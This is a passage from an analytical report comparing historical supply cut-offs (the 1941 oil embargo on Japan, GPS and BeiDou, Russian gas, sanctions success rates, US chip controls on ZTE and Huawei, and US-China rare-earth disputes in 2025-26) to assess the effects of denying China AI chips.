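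American officials also misjudged the danger. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to answer an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Indies. An suggests that when Japan proposed a summit on 8 August instead of attacking, officials probably took it as a sign that the pressure was working. Acheson thought no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster.

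### How the shrinking stock mattered

Under the embargo, Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. By September the war minister was telling students to save fuel, according to a document held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) lists the assumptions behind the attack. The first was that the longer Japan waited to fight, the worse its chances would be.

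Suppose a country cut off from oil imports has enough fuel for 24 months of war, and uses half as much per month in peacetime. If it negotiates for a year, it has enough left to fight for 18 months. After two years of talks, it has enough for 12. Even a government that would prefer a settlement has to consider that each month of talks weakens both its bargaining position and its military position.

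Settling would also have required a major concession from Japan, because Washington wanted it to leave China as well as Indochina before trade could resume. Record argues that no Japanese leader could have accepted this, because it meant giving up the empire and depending on American trade again. Japan chose to take the oil of the Indies by force, and the raid on Pearl Harbor protected the flank of that campaign.

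Japan and the United States might have gone to war even without the embargo. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, had allied itself with Germany, and had decided before the freeze to move into southern Indochina. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. An likewise thinks the two countries' aims in East Asia were too far apart for diplomacy to reconcile. Yet Record also holds that the embargo prompted Japan's decision to invade Southeast Asia. Both can be true if the embargo mainly affected when Japan went to war. Japan already wanted the Indies, and losing American oil made waiting too damaging. This supports Copeland's theory that expected losses of trade can push a state towards war, but only for a state that was already considering war.

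Three differences between chips and oil make the Japanese case less alarming. Oil is used up, whereas China's existing data centres would not stop working on a known date after an import ban. Rented compute is more vulnerable than oil, though, because the customer has no reserve. Japan could also hope to capture oilfields and pump from them, but an invader who captured a chip factory in Taiwan today would still need foreign machines, materials and engineers to run it. Finally, Japan's navy could not sail without fuel oil, whereas a ban on AI chips would mostly hit commercial companies first.

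### Satellite navigation, 1993 to 2020

China responded differently to its experience with the American Global Positioning System (GPS), by building a substitute. In the Chinese account, the United States used GPS against China twice. In July 1993 Washington accused the Yinhe, a Chinese cargo ship, of carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships tried to intercept it, and the ship is said to have lost its GPS signal on the high seas. In 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, China fired three missiles into the sea near the island. The first landed as planned, about 18 kilometres from a Taiwanese base at Keelung, and China lost track of the other two.

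The evidence that Washington caused these failures is thin. For 1996, it comes largely from Chinese officers speaking long afterwards. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports the account of a retired senior official. A later South China Morning Post article refers only to "suggestions" that the American military had disrupted the signal, and Andrews calls the incident alleged. GW Prime's *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis* attributes the claim to China. In the Yinhe case, Washington also could not have cut off a single ship the way a cloud provider closes an account, because GPS satellites broadcast to every receiver in view. It would have had to jam the signal locally or degrade it over a wider area.

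The suspicion was still reasonable, because the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate in the system's early years through a feature called Selective Availability. NDU Press (2022) puts the added error at 50 metres horizontally and 100 metres vertically. Even without proof of sabotage in 1996, a military planner in Beijing could see that Washington could interfere with guidance that Chinese missiles depended on.

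China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. It finished the first phase in 2002 and the second in 2012, according to the EurAsian Times' *“Breathing Fire” After Yinhe Embarrassment, China’s Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS*, and completed global coverage in July 2020. Chinese planners had conceived a national system in the 1980s, as Andrews notes, so neither incident can have been its origin. At most, the incidents made the project more urgent and easier to fund. The humiliation story also helps officials who want money for other forms of independence, which is a reason for some caution in interpreting how often they tell it.

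The case fits the prediction that distrust drives a target towards independent supply. It also suggests that a suspected cut-off can have the same effect as a real one, because an unexplained missile failure can raise the target's estimate of the danger whether or not the supplier caused it.

AI chips would be much harder for China to replace than GPS. A navigation signal serves any number of users, so China needed only some 30 to 35 satellites to free its whole economy and army from GPS, whereas every additional AI model or customer needs more chips. A navigation system that locates a missile to within a few metres also stays useful for years, while a country that matched today's best AI chips would have to match better ones soon afterwards. Even with satellites, China took 24 years to get from the missile failure to global coverage, though it could already launch its own. On the other hand,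 a Chinese chipmaker that takes over Nvidia's customers gains revenue. GPS was free, so American companies lost no sales when Washington restricted the signal, and China earned nothing from an early BeiDou to help pay for the next phase.

### Russian gas for Europe since 2021

Europe moved away from Russian gas much faster. For decades Russia had provided 35 to 45 per cent of the European Union's gas, according to ACER (2026), the EU's energy regulator. Most of it came through pipelines under long-term contracts with state-controlled Gazprom. In the summer of 2021 Gazprom stopped its direct short-term sales and was slow to refill, before the winter, the storage sites it used in Europe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several contracts broke down and flows through the Yamal pipeline ended. Gazprom then cut deliveries through Nord Stream, under the Baltic, before explosions wrecked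 that pipeline in September. The route through Ukraine closed when its transit agreement expired at the end of 2024.

By September 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 14 per cent, counting both pipeline gas and shipped liquefied natural gas (LNG). Imports from Russia fell from more than 167 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 38.5 billion in 2024, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. Norway now supplies roughly 30 per cent of the EU's gas imports, and the United States supplies more than 60 per cent of its LNG.

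The cut-off hurt both Russia and Europe. Russia lost a market for about 128 billion cubic metres of gas a year, over three-quarters of what it had sold to the EU. Much of that gas came from fields in western Siberia with pipelines running to Europe, so Gazprom could not easily send it elsewhere. Europeans paid high prices, especially in 2022, used less gas and built new terminals and pipelines, a process that the Council of the EU describes as lengthy and costly. European governments kept their sanctions and continued to arm Ukraine, so Russia did not get the concessions it might have wanted.

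The EU has since decided to make the break permanent. A regulation of January 2026 banned new Russian gas contracts from 18 March and let existing ones continue for a limited time. Imports under long-term LNG contracts must stop on 1 January 2027, and pipeline imports by the end of September 2027, or by 1 November at the latest. For a supplier that hopes to resume trade after a crisis, a target that responds to lost supplies by banning their return is worse than one that only builds a reserve.

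Some EU countries have found it hard to give up Russian gas, which still met about 12 per cent of EU demand in the first five months of 2026. Pipeline imports from Russia rose by 7 per cent on the year before, and LNG imports by 11 per cent. ACER attributes the rise partly to buyers bringing deliveries forward ahead of the ban, and partly to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made other supplies scarcer. Hungary, Slovakia and Greece still have long-term pipeline contracts, and landlocked countries have fewer alternatives. Europe has also replaced some of its dependence on Russia with dependence on American LNG.

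China could not replace American chips in two or three years, the way Europe replaced most of its Russian gas. Europe could use Norwegian gas instead, and a buyer with an import terminal can order liquefied gas from many countries, but China has no comparable second source of advanced chips abroad. Gazprom's losses were also largely the Russian state's losses, which the state had decided to accept, whereas American chip companies would lose their Chinese revenue because of a decision by a government they can lobby.

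### Success rates for sanctions

Three cases are too few to show how often economic pressure works. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes from 1914 to 2000, divided into 204 observations by target and goal. It scored each observation from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the sanctioning government achieved its aim, and how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A government that got everything it wanted (4) with only minor help from sanctions (2) would score 8, a failure. By this standard, 34 per cent of the observations were successes.

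The success rate varied with the demand and the target. Sanctions worked in 51 per cent of cases with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in about 30 per cent of those seeking a major policy change. They worked in 46 per cent of cases against friendly countries and 19 per cent against hostile ones. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. When the aim was a major policy change short of damaging the target's military strength, sanctions against autocracies worked in only 9 per cent of cases. There were few such cases, but they are probably the most similar to a demand that China restrain its AI programme.

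Robert Pape thinks even these figures are too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined an earlier edition of the dataset, with 115 cases and 40 claimed successes. He found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the claimed successes. In another 8 there was no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or about 4 per cent of all cases. Much of the disagreement is about whether to credit sanctions or force when a government uses both. Hufbauer and colleagues consider sanctions a necessary part of many campaigns that relied mainly on force, while Pape wants to know what sanctions can achieve alone. Pape's question is more relevant to someone who values a cut-off as an alternative to force.

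Pape's definition also excludes much of American chip policy. He separates sanctions, which aim to change a government's conduct, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken its military capabilities. Lasting denial of chips would be closer to economic warfare. His 4 per cent figure therefore applies only to the use of chips as leverage, and is weak evidence about whether export controls slow Chinese AI.

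Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments actually imposed. To include threats, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened to in the other 567. The success rate depends heavily on the definition and on how one treats the 388 cases with no known final outcome:

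| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| The sanctioning side gets more of what it wanted than the target does | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

Under the broadest definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanctions began. The success rate was 46 per cent in the 567 cases that ended as threats and 37 per cent in the 845 cases in which governments imposed sanctions. This comparison overstates the success of threats, because a threat that fails and leads to sanctions counts among the imposed cases. If every case had begun with a threat, threats would have succeeded in 262 of 1,412 cases, or 19 per cent. The true success rate for threats lies between 19 and 46 per cent,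 if cases with unknown outcomes count as failures.

Failures are over-represented among documented cut-offs because of a selection effect. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so as soon as it believes the threat, so sanctions fall mostly on targets that have already decided to resist. Only five of the 116 cases in the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer dataset ended at the threat stage, and four of those were coded as complete successes. Drezner tested the idea on American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where threats are usually public, and found that threats won larger concessions than sanctions did.

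Hidden successes against China may not be common. Nearly half of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected were purely trade disputes, and Drezner's evidence came from such disputes too. His theory predicts that adversaries concede least, and that they face long deadlocks when they disagree over something they cannot divide. Other findings are more encouraging for a government threatening to cut off compute. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* reports that threats work better the more they would cost the target, and losing access to advanced chips would be very costly. Sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51 per cent of the cases with known outcomes, compared with 31 per cent for countries acting alone. Chip controls already depend on Japan, the Netherlands and other allies, although China is a far larger target than most countries in these datasets.

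Selection also hides the risk of war. Roosevelt kept selling oil to Japan for two years because he feared that stopping would lead to fighting. If governments usually avoid the cut-offs they consider most dangerous, the ones they impose will make cut-offs in general look safer than they are. The many sanctions that drew no military retaliation are therefore weak evidence that China would not retaliate militarily against a sudden, complete loss of compute.

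## Denied processors, ZTE and Huawei, 2015 to 2023

The US cut-offs of computing hardware were public, whereas China never established that Washington had interfered with its GPS signal. Between 2014 and 2020 the US government stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres, barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts and cut Huawei off from advanced chips. By 2023 China was making far more capable chips of its own. But Beijing had been funding domestic processors since well before the first of these cut-offs, so it might have made much of that progress anyway.

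### Intel processors and two supercomputers

Tianhe-2, a supercomputer built by China's National University of Defense Technology, led the world ranking from June 2013 to November 2015. Most of its computing power came from 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, chips that take over the heaviest calculations from a computer's main processors. The university planned to replace them with Intel's next model. *China's HPC development in the next 5 years* (Qian, 2016) dates the approval of that plan to July 2014. In August the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence for such sales, then refused to grant one, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015).

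BIS added the university and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List in February 2015 (Federal Register, 2015). It believed the Tianhe machines were used for nuclear weapons work, but one of their designers denied this to Scientific Computing World.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It reached 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second) on the ranking's standard test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed, and all its processors were Chinese. The processor's design is too old to have been a rapid response to the American refusal.

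The processor, the SW26010, belongs to the ShenWei line, which goes back to at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). An earlier ShenWei chip had powered a smaller supercomputer in 2011. Zheng, Li and colleagues described the new design in *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (2015). They submitted the paper in November 2013, nine months before Intel learned that it needed a licence, and revised it in October 2014. By then they had completed the logic design of the whole chip and the physical layout for a test version, and had built a slow working model from 374 programmable chips. The model had 256 computing cores and 4 managing cores, the same numbers as the SW26010. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) cites this paper for the general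 architecture of the SW26010.

The design still changed a good deal. Zheng and colleagues planned for a clock speed of 1 gigahertz and about 1 teraflop (a trillion calculations a second), but the finished chip ran at 1.45 gigahertz and reached 3.06 teraflops. The engineers kept the layout, raised the clock speed by 45 per cent and doubled the arithmetic each core could do per cycle, from about 4 calculations to about 8, based on dividing each chip's speed by its clock rate and number of cores.

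They had little time to do any of this in response to the refusal, because programmers were already using a pilot system around mid-2015, according to Fu and colleagues. Feldman also thinks the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's timetable (*China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, 2016). The money also came from existing programmes. China's Ministry of Science and Technology credits state projects under the 2011 to 2015 five-year plan (*Independent & Controllable “Sunway TaihuLight” Crowned as World’s Fastest Supercomputer*, 2016).

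The refusal had a much clearer effect on Tianhe-2. The defence university replaced the Intel accelerators with its own chip, the Matrix-2000, though the main processors were still Intel's. The upgraded machine would use 35,584 of these chips at about 2.46 teraflops each, providing some 87 of its 95 petaflops, by the figures in Feldman (2017), *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. WikiChip notes that the Matrix-2000 was in planning before the ban, but the upgrade plan of July 2014 shows that the university still meant to buy from Intel. The refusal put the Chinese chip in one of the world's largest computers. It also delayed the upgrade, which was still under way in September 2017. Intel's chips would probably have brought Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared.

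An earlier case suggests that without the refusal, Chinese engineers might have kept choosing foreign chips, which they had good reason to prefer while they were available. The designers of the Dawning 6000 supercomputer had intended to use a Chinese processor called Loongson, but the machine that ranked second in the world in 2010 ran on Intel and Nvidia chips, according to Scientific Computing World.

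State planners reacted to the refusal much more strongly than commercial buyers did. Qian, who presented China's next national supercomputing programme in December 2016, listed "self-controllable technologies" among its aims and called this a lesson of the embargo. Planning had begun in 2014, so the embargo probably affected the programme's content more than the decision to create it. In July 2015, managers at Sugon and Inspur, two Chinese server makers, told Scientific Computing World that they did not expect the commercial market to switch to Chinese processors soon.

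The Register had predicted that a shell company could get round the ban. BIS later found that the defence university had kept buying under another name and from four addresses that were not on the list, according to the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). In the same notice, BIS added Sugon and the institute behind the ShenWei chips. In April 2021 it listed seven more supercomputing organisations, some of them chip designers, according to the Federal Register. By then Washington was trying to hold back the makers of substitute chips as well as the original customers.

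### ZTE, 2018

The Intel refusal affected a few state laboratories, but the next cut-off nearly closed ZTE, a commercial company and China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment. ZTE had broken American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Under a March 2017 settlement, BIS suspended a denial order, which bars a company from receiving goods subject to US export controls, on condition that ZTE answered its questions truthfully. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Denial Order* describes these terms and the further questions that BIS asked in February 2018. BIS concluded that ZTE had made false statements, and on 15 April it activated the order for seven years.

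On 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE told investors that its main operations had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in its products, according to JD Supra. That share understates ZTE's dependence, because a company cannot sell a phone without its main chip, even if it can buy every other part.

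ZTE survived because Xi intervened with President Trump, according to DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core*. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it. The order in the Federal Register (2018) put ZTE on probation for ten years. If the company breaks the terms, BIS can collect a suspended penalty of $400 million and impose a new ten-year ban. BIS is thus withholding denial on written conditions, so ZTE knows what would trigger it.

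The order worked as leverage over a company. ZTE accepted strict terms to get its supplies back, and China's leader used political capital on its behalf. But BIS wanted ZTE to obey American export law, which is a modest aim by the standards of the sanctions literature. The episode is weak evidence of whether a similar threat could make Beijing change its own security policy.

DigiChina notes that many people in China thought ZTE had been reckless, but were more struck by Washington's ability to nearly destroy a major Chinese company. Xi called for self-reliance in core technologies at a national conference that April, and raised technological independence again in a speech at the Three Gorges Dam on 26 April (Schrader 2018, *UK, Japan Companies Help China to Counter US's Tech Leverage*). In 2019 the China Leadership Monitor found a widespread belief among Chinese policymakers and analysts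 that American technology policy aimed to contain China. Anyone who believed that would expect more cut-offs even if every Chinese company obeyed the rules.

The Chinese government was already spending on chips before the ban. Its main chip fund had closed a new round worth an estimated $32 billion the month before, according to Firstpost. After the ban, the fund planned to spend a larger share of its money on designing chips in China, relative to other uses such as financing overseas deals. Firstpost also quotes a 20 April editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which blamed slow progress in chips on the lack of "a key driving force". Years of official support had not given Chinese companies enough reason to buy Chinese chips.

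### Huawei, 2019 to 2023

ZTE regained its supplies by accepting American terms, but Huawei had no comparable way to get its restrictions lifted. BIS put Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers then needed licences, but TSMC in Taiwan could keep making chips that Huawei had designed. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips, and in August to chips that other companies had designed. Huawei lost its main supply that September, after using the sixteen months since its listing to build up a stock of chips.

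The aims of the controls also widened. According to CSIS, the US government worried first about Huawei's role in 5G mobile networks, then about its use of American technology to escape US export controls, and eventually about its chip design and manufacturing in general. Huawei could hardly resolve that last concern by promising to obey the rules, as ZTE had done.

Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. The controls explain much of the fall, directly and indirectly. Huawei had sold its Honor phone brand in late 2020 because Honor could not get parts while it belonged to a company on the US Entity List, so Huawei's 2021 revenue no longer included Honor's sales.

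Like Huawei, most companies listed by BIS shrink but do not collapse. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial data from 2012 to 2024 to compare changes at listed and unlisted firms. They estimated that listing reduced revenue by an average of 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, relative to what they would have been without listing, but they found no significant effect on solvency. They could not observe whether listed firms had moved business to new companies outside the list, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to those companies.

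In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. The figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and lower numbers mean newer and more efficient chips. The phone showed that Huawei could again get advanced processors in quantity without TSMC, although SMIC relied on foreign machines to make them. The cut-off had made Huawei less dependent on foreign factories but left it with worse chips than the 5-nanometre ones TSMC had made for it in 2020.

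Huawei announced its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, before it was on the Entity List, and TSMC made the first Ascend 910 processors. Huawei was therefore already in the AI chip business when the controls of 2020 cut it off from TSMC and gave it a strong reason to help SMIC improve. Later American controls on Nvidia's chips also gave Huawei customers among Chinese AI companies, which had seldom needed an alternative to Nvidia before.

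### State plans and private customers

China's main plans for self-sufficiency in chips came before the ZTE and Huawei controls. American Affairs identifies a turning point in 2014, when the government issued guidelines for the chip industry and set up its national investment fund. Made in China 2025, a wider industrial plan, followed in 2015. Even the slogan about core technologies that an official speaker used after the ZTE ban dated back to at least 2006, by DigiChina's account. Any effect of the cut-offs has to show up as a change from what was already under way:

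| Cut-off | Already under way | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors, 2014–15 | TaihuLight's processor was well advanced, and the Matrix-2000 was in planning | Tianhe-2 used the Matrix-2000, and the next state programme favoured domestic technology, but commercial server makers stayed with Intel and AMD |
| ZTE, 2018 | The state chip fund had just raised about $32 billion | The fund planned to put more into domestic chip design, and leaders pressed harder for self-reliance |
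| Huawei, 2019–20 | Huawei already designed phone and AI chips, which TSMC made | Huawei turned to SMIC and returned in 2023 with a Chinese-made phone processor |

On one reading of this record, Beijing had already fixed its policy and would have reached much the same point without the cut-offs. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* supports this reading with the example of solar-cell manufacturing equipment. The United States never restricted its export, yet China came to dominate the industry. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, became a leading domestic supplier of both solar and chip-making equipment. On this view, continued sales would only have earned American companies money until Chinese ones replaced them.

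CSIS itself notes that chip-making machines are far more complex, which weakens the solar example. A Chinese company could win solar customers with a cheap machine that worked well enough. An advanced chipmaker loses more from a poor machine, because one bad step can ruin a costly batch. It is therefore reluctant to try an unproven local supplier while it can buy a good foreign machine, even if the government pays that supplier to develop one.

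The opposite reading is that the cut-offs created customers for domestic chips. In its account of the ZTE and Huawei bans, CSET describes self-reliance as a party slogan that the technology industry had adopted reluctantly, until American pressure produced a strong consensus behind it. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits public investment, official purchasing rules and a heightened sense of supply risk for the later move to Chinese chips and equipment. In terms of the reserve model, Beijing already thought a cut-off likely enough to pay for protection. Private companies had been leaving that cost to the state, but ZTE's near-collapse made them think a cut-off more likely.

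Several studies that Albertson and colleagues review measure parts of this effect. Liu and colleagues (2024) examined a 2007 American rule that restricted some exports with military uses. Chinese firms exposed to lost imports under the rule raised their research spending by roughly 50 per cent and filed more patents. Four other studies found that Entity Listings led to more research, patents or other signs of innovation. Crosignani and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese targets made up for lost American suppliers with new Chinese and other non-American ones. When Beijing restricted rare earths in 2010, innovation also surged in industries outside China that used them.

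These results are better evidence of effort than of independence. A patent may have little commercial value, and a Chinese company that replaces an American supplier with a Japanese one still depends on a foreign government. The estimates may also understate how much the controls encouraged substitution, because they compare listed firms with unlisted ones that may have started buying Chinese chips as a precaution after seeing what happened to ZTE. This is likely, because Crosignani and colleagues also found that American suppliers of listed firms stopped exporting to other Chinese customers.

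The cut-offs appear to have given China's chip industry customers rather than funding. Beijing's plans of 2014 and 2015 and the timing of the $32 billion round indicate that it would have financed the industry anyway. The cut-offs added buyers who could no longer choose a better foreign product. Tianhe-2 is the clearest small example, since its builders had chosen Intel a month before Washington intervened. Huawei is the most important, because it brought SMIC large orders and years of experience in designing advanced chips. None of the studies estimates how many years China saved by gaining these customers, but both Tianhe-2 and Huawei lost time or performance in the switch.

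The ZTE case might have shown whether demand for domestic chips fades once foreign supplies return, but Washington put Huawei on the Entity List ten months after lifting the ZTE ban. Chinese companies had little time in between to regain confidence in American suppliers.

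## Design software, subsidiaries and rare earths: the exchange of cut-offs since 2025

China did not impose a comparable loss on the United States when Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei, but in 2025 it did so twice, using rare earths as leverage. These are 17 metals that manufacturers need in small amounts for strong magnets, lasers and other parts. Both times the two governments agreed within three months to restore supplies, which makes these exchanges the best test so far of how retaliation affects a cut-off.

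In December 2024, BIS extended its chip export controls to high-bandwidth memory. China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day, saying it would in principle stop approving exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, infrared lenses and ammunition. American buyers still obtained some of these metals through other countries, and the restrictions gave China much less leverage than its later controls on magnets.

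### Magnets and design software, April to July 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Within ten days, retaliation had raised the American tariff on Chinese goods to 145 per cent and the Chinese tariff on American goods to 125 per cent. On 4 April China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures, such as those in a car's motor. The same month China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

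China's slow licensing of magnet exports had nearly the same effect as an outright ban. By early June, according to the European car-parts association CLEPA, Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications. Chinese customs recorded 46 tonnes of magnet exports to the United States in May, 93 per cent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and several European suppliers shut down production lines. The licensing rule covered exports to every country, so it also hurt companies whose governments had no part in the tariff dispute.

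On 12 May the two sides agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to lift its other countermeasures. American officials soon complained that China was still not issuing the magnet licences. In the last week of May the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens to stop selling chip design software to China. It also halted exports of engine parts for China's new airliner and of ethane, a raw material for plastics that Chinese plants buy mainly from the United States.

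Negotiators agreed in London on 10 June to undo both sets of controls. Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month, and in early July the Commerce Department let the software and ethane sales resume. Chinese chip designers had lost access to new software and support for about five weeks, too short a time to affect chips already in production.

This outcome roughly fits the bargaining formula given earlier, by which neither side concedes anything if both are under equal pressure. Each side got back what it had lost. The United States may have conceded slightly more, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the magnet deal included permission for Nvidia to sell its H20 chips in China again.

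Washington halted the software in retaliation, so the episode is as much evidence of American counter-leverage as of China's leverage. Magnet exports recovered before Washington lifted the halt, which suggests that the halt, or the prospect of ending it, helped persuade Beijing to allow them. But Beijing also wanted to keep the lower tariffs agreed in Geneva, and it may have been planning to issue more licences anyway. The evidence does not show how much each factor mattered.

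### The subsidiaries rule and China's answer

The July settlement lasted less than three months. On 29 September BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it extended licensing requirements to companies at least 50 per cent owned by organisations on the Entity List, on a separate list of military users, or on certain sanctions lists. The shares of several listed owners counted together, so if two listed companies each held 30 per cent of a third, an American supplier needed a licence to sell to the third.

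BIS introduced the rule because listed organisations such as China's defence university had gone on buying American goods under other names. With an ownership test, a listed company can no longer escape the controls by setting up a new subsidiary. But the test also subjected a very large number of unnamed companies to the controls at once, and left suppliers to find out who owned their customers.

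Beijing responded ten days later, on 9 October. The Ministry of Commerce added five more rare earths to the seven it already controlled and announced rules for goods made outside China. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Officials would review applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. The package also covered lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

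The October rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control chips made in Taiwan with American tools. Beijing asserted a similar right over motors made in Germany with Chinese rare earths. The rules would have been hard to enforce, because few manufacturers know where all the metal in their products comes from. China also has fewer ways than the United States to punish foreign companies that ignore its rules, and its strongest sanction would have been to stop supplying them with magnets.

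The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "critical software". In less than two weeks, the dispute had escalated from a rule about subsidiaries to a threat to most trade between the two countries.

### Nexperia

The autumn exchange also stopped car factories, which ran short of simple chips rather than magnets. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, mostly in Europe, and packages about 70 per cent of them in China. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia too. On 30 September, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions, and an Amsterdam court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese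 plants from exporting.

Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America, and other carmakers warned that they had only weeks of supply left. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes the dispute as likely related to the Affiliates Rule. The dates support this, as does American officials' warning to the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempt from the controls. The Dutch government gave a different reason, saying it feared that the existing chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe.

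Nexperia's chips sell for cents and have nothing to do with AI. Washington had not targeted them, and Beijing banned their export in response to a Dutch decision, yet American car production was soon at risk. A government planning a limited cut-off may be able to predict its rival's first response, but it is less likely to predict what third countries will do and how the rival will respond to them.

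### The truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. China would pause its October rules, and Beijing said the United States had agreed to roll back the Affiliates Rule in return (Bloomberg, *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths*, 2025). Both suspensions began on 10 November. China also agreed to let Nexperia's plants resume shipments (Fortune, 2025).

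The deal covered much more than export controls. The United States halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, as Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* explains, and suspended measures against China's shipping industry. China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028 and to end its antitrust and anti-dumping investigations of American chip companies. It also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and its ban on dual-use exports to the 16 American organisations. With so many items involved, nobody can say exactly which concessions China won with its rare earth controls. But Washington had presented the Affiliates Rule as a matter of national security and suspended it after only six weeks, which suggests that China's export controls had put Washington under real pressure.

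Beijing gave up less than Washington did on the controls that each side had introduced that autumn. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which was already in force, and in return Beijing set aside its October rules, most of which were not due to start until November or December. China also kept the licensing system of April 2025, which had caused the spring shortages. The White House said that China would issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, and that this amounted to removing the April controls in practice. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that press reports suggested otherwise. In December China's ministry more or less confirmed that it was issuing such licences, according to Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*. China could still stop renewing them.

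### Throttled magnets and the countermeasures of August 2026

The truce held through 2026, but Beijing continued to decide how many magnets each country got. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) found that China exported more magnets in the first half of the year than ever before, while limiting sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan. Customs data in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) show that the United States received 512 tonnes in August, 13 per cent less than a year earlier and 20 per cent less than in July. This was still eleven times as much as in May 2025. One month's decline could be chance, although it came just before Xi was due in Washington.

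Japan fared worse after its prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Beijing tightened its export controls on Japan two months later. Magnet shipments to Japan were 52 per cent lower in July 2026 than a year before, and 17 per cent lower in August. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) also reports a 95 per cent fall in exports of unwrought tungsten, a metal used in cutting tools and armour-piercing ammunition. Most of that fall probably reflects Chinese policy, because a country can hardly find new suppliers for nearly all its tungsten in a year. Beijing had now used export controls against a country that had imposed no new cut-off on China, but whose leader had said something it disliked.

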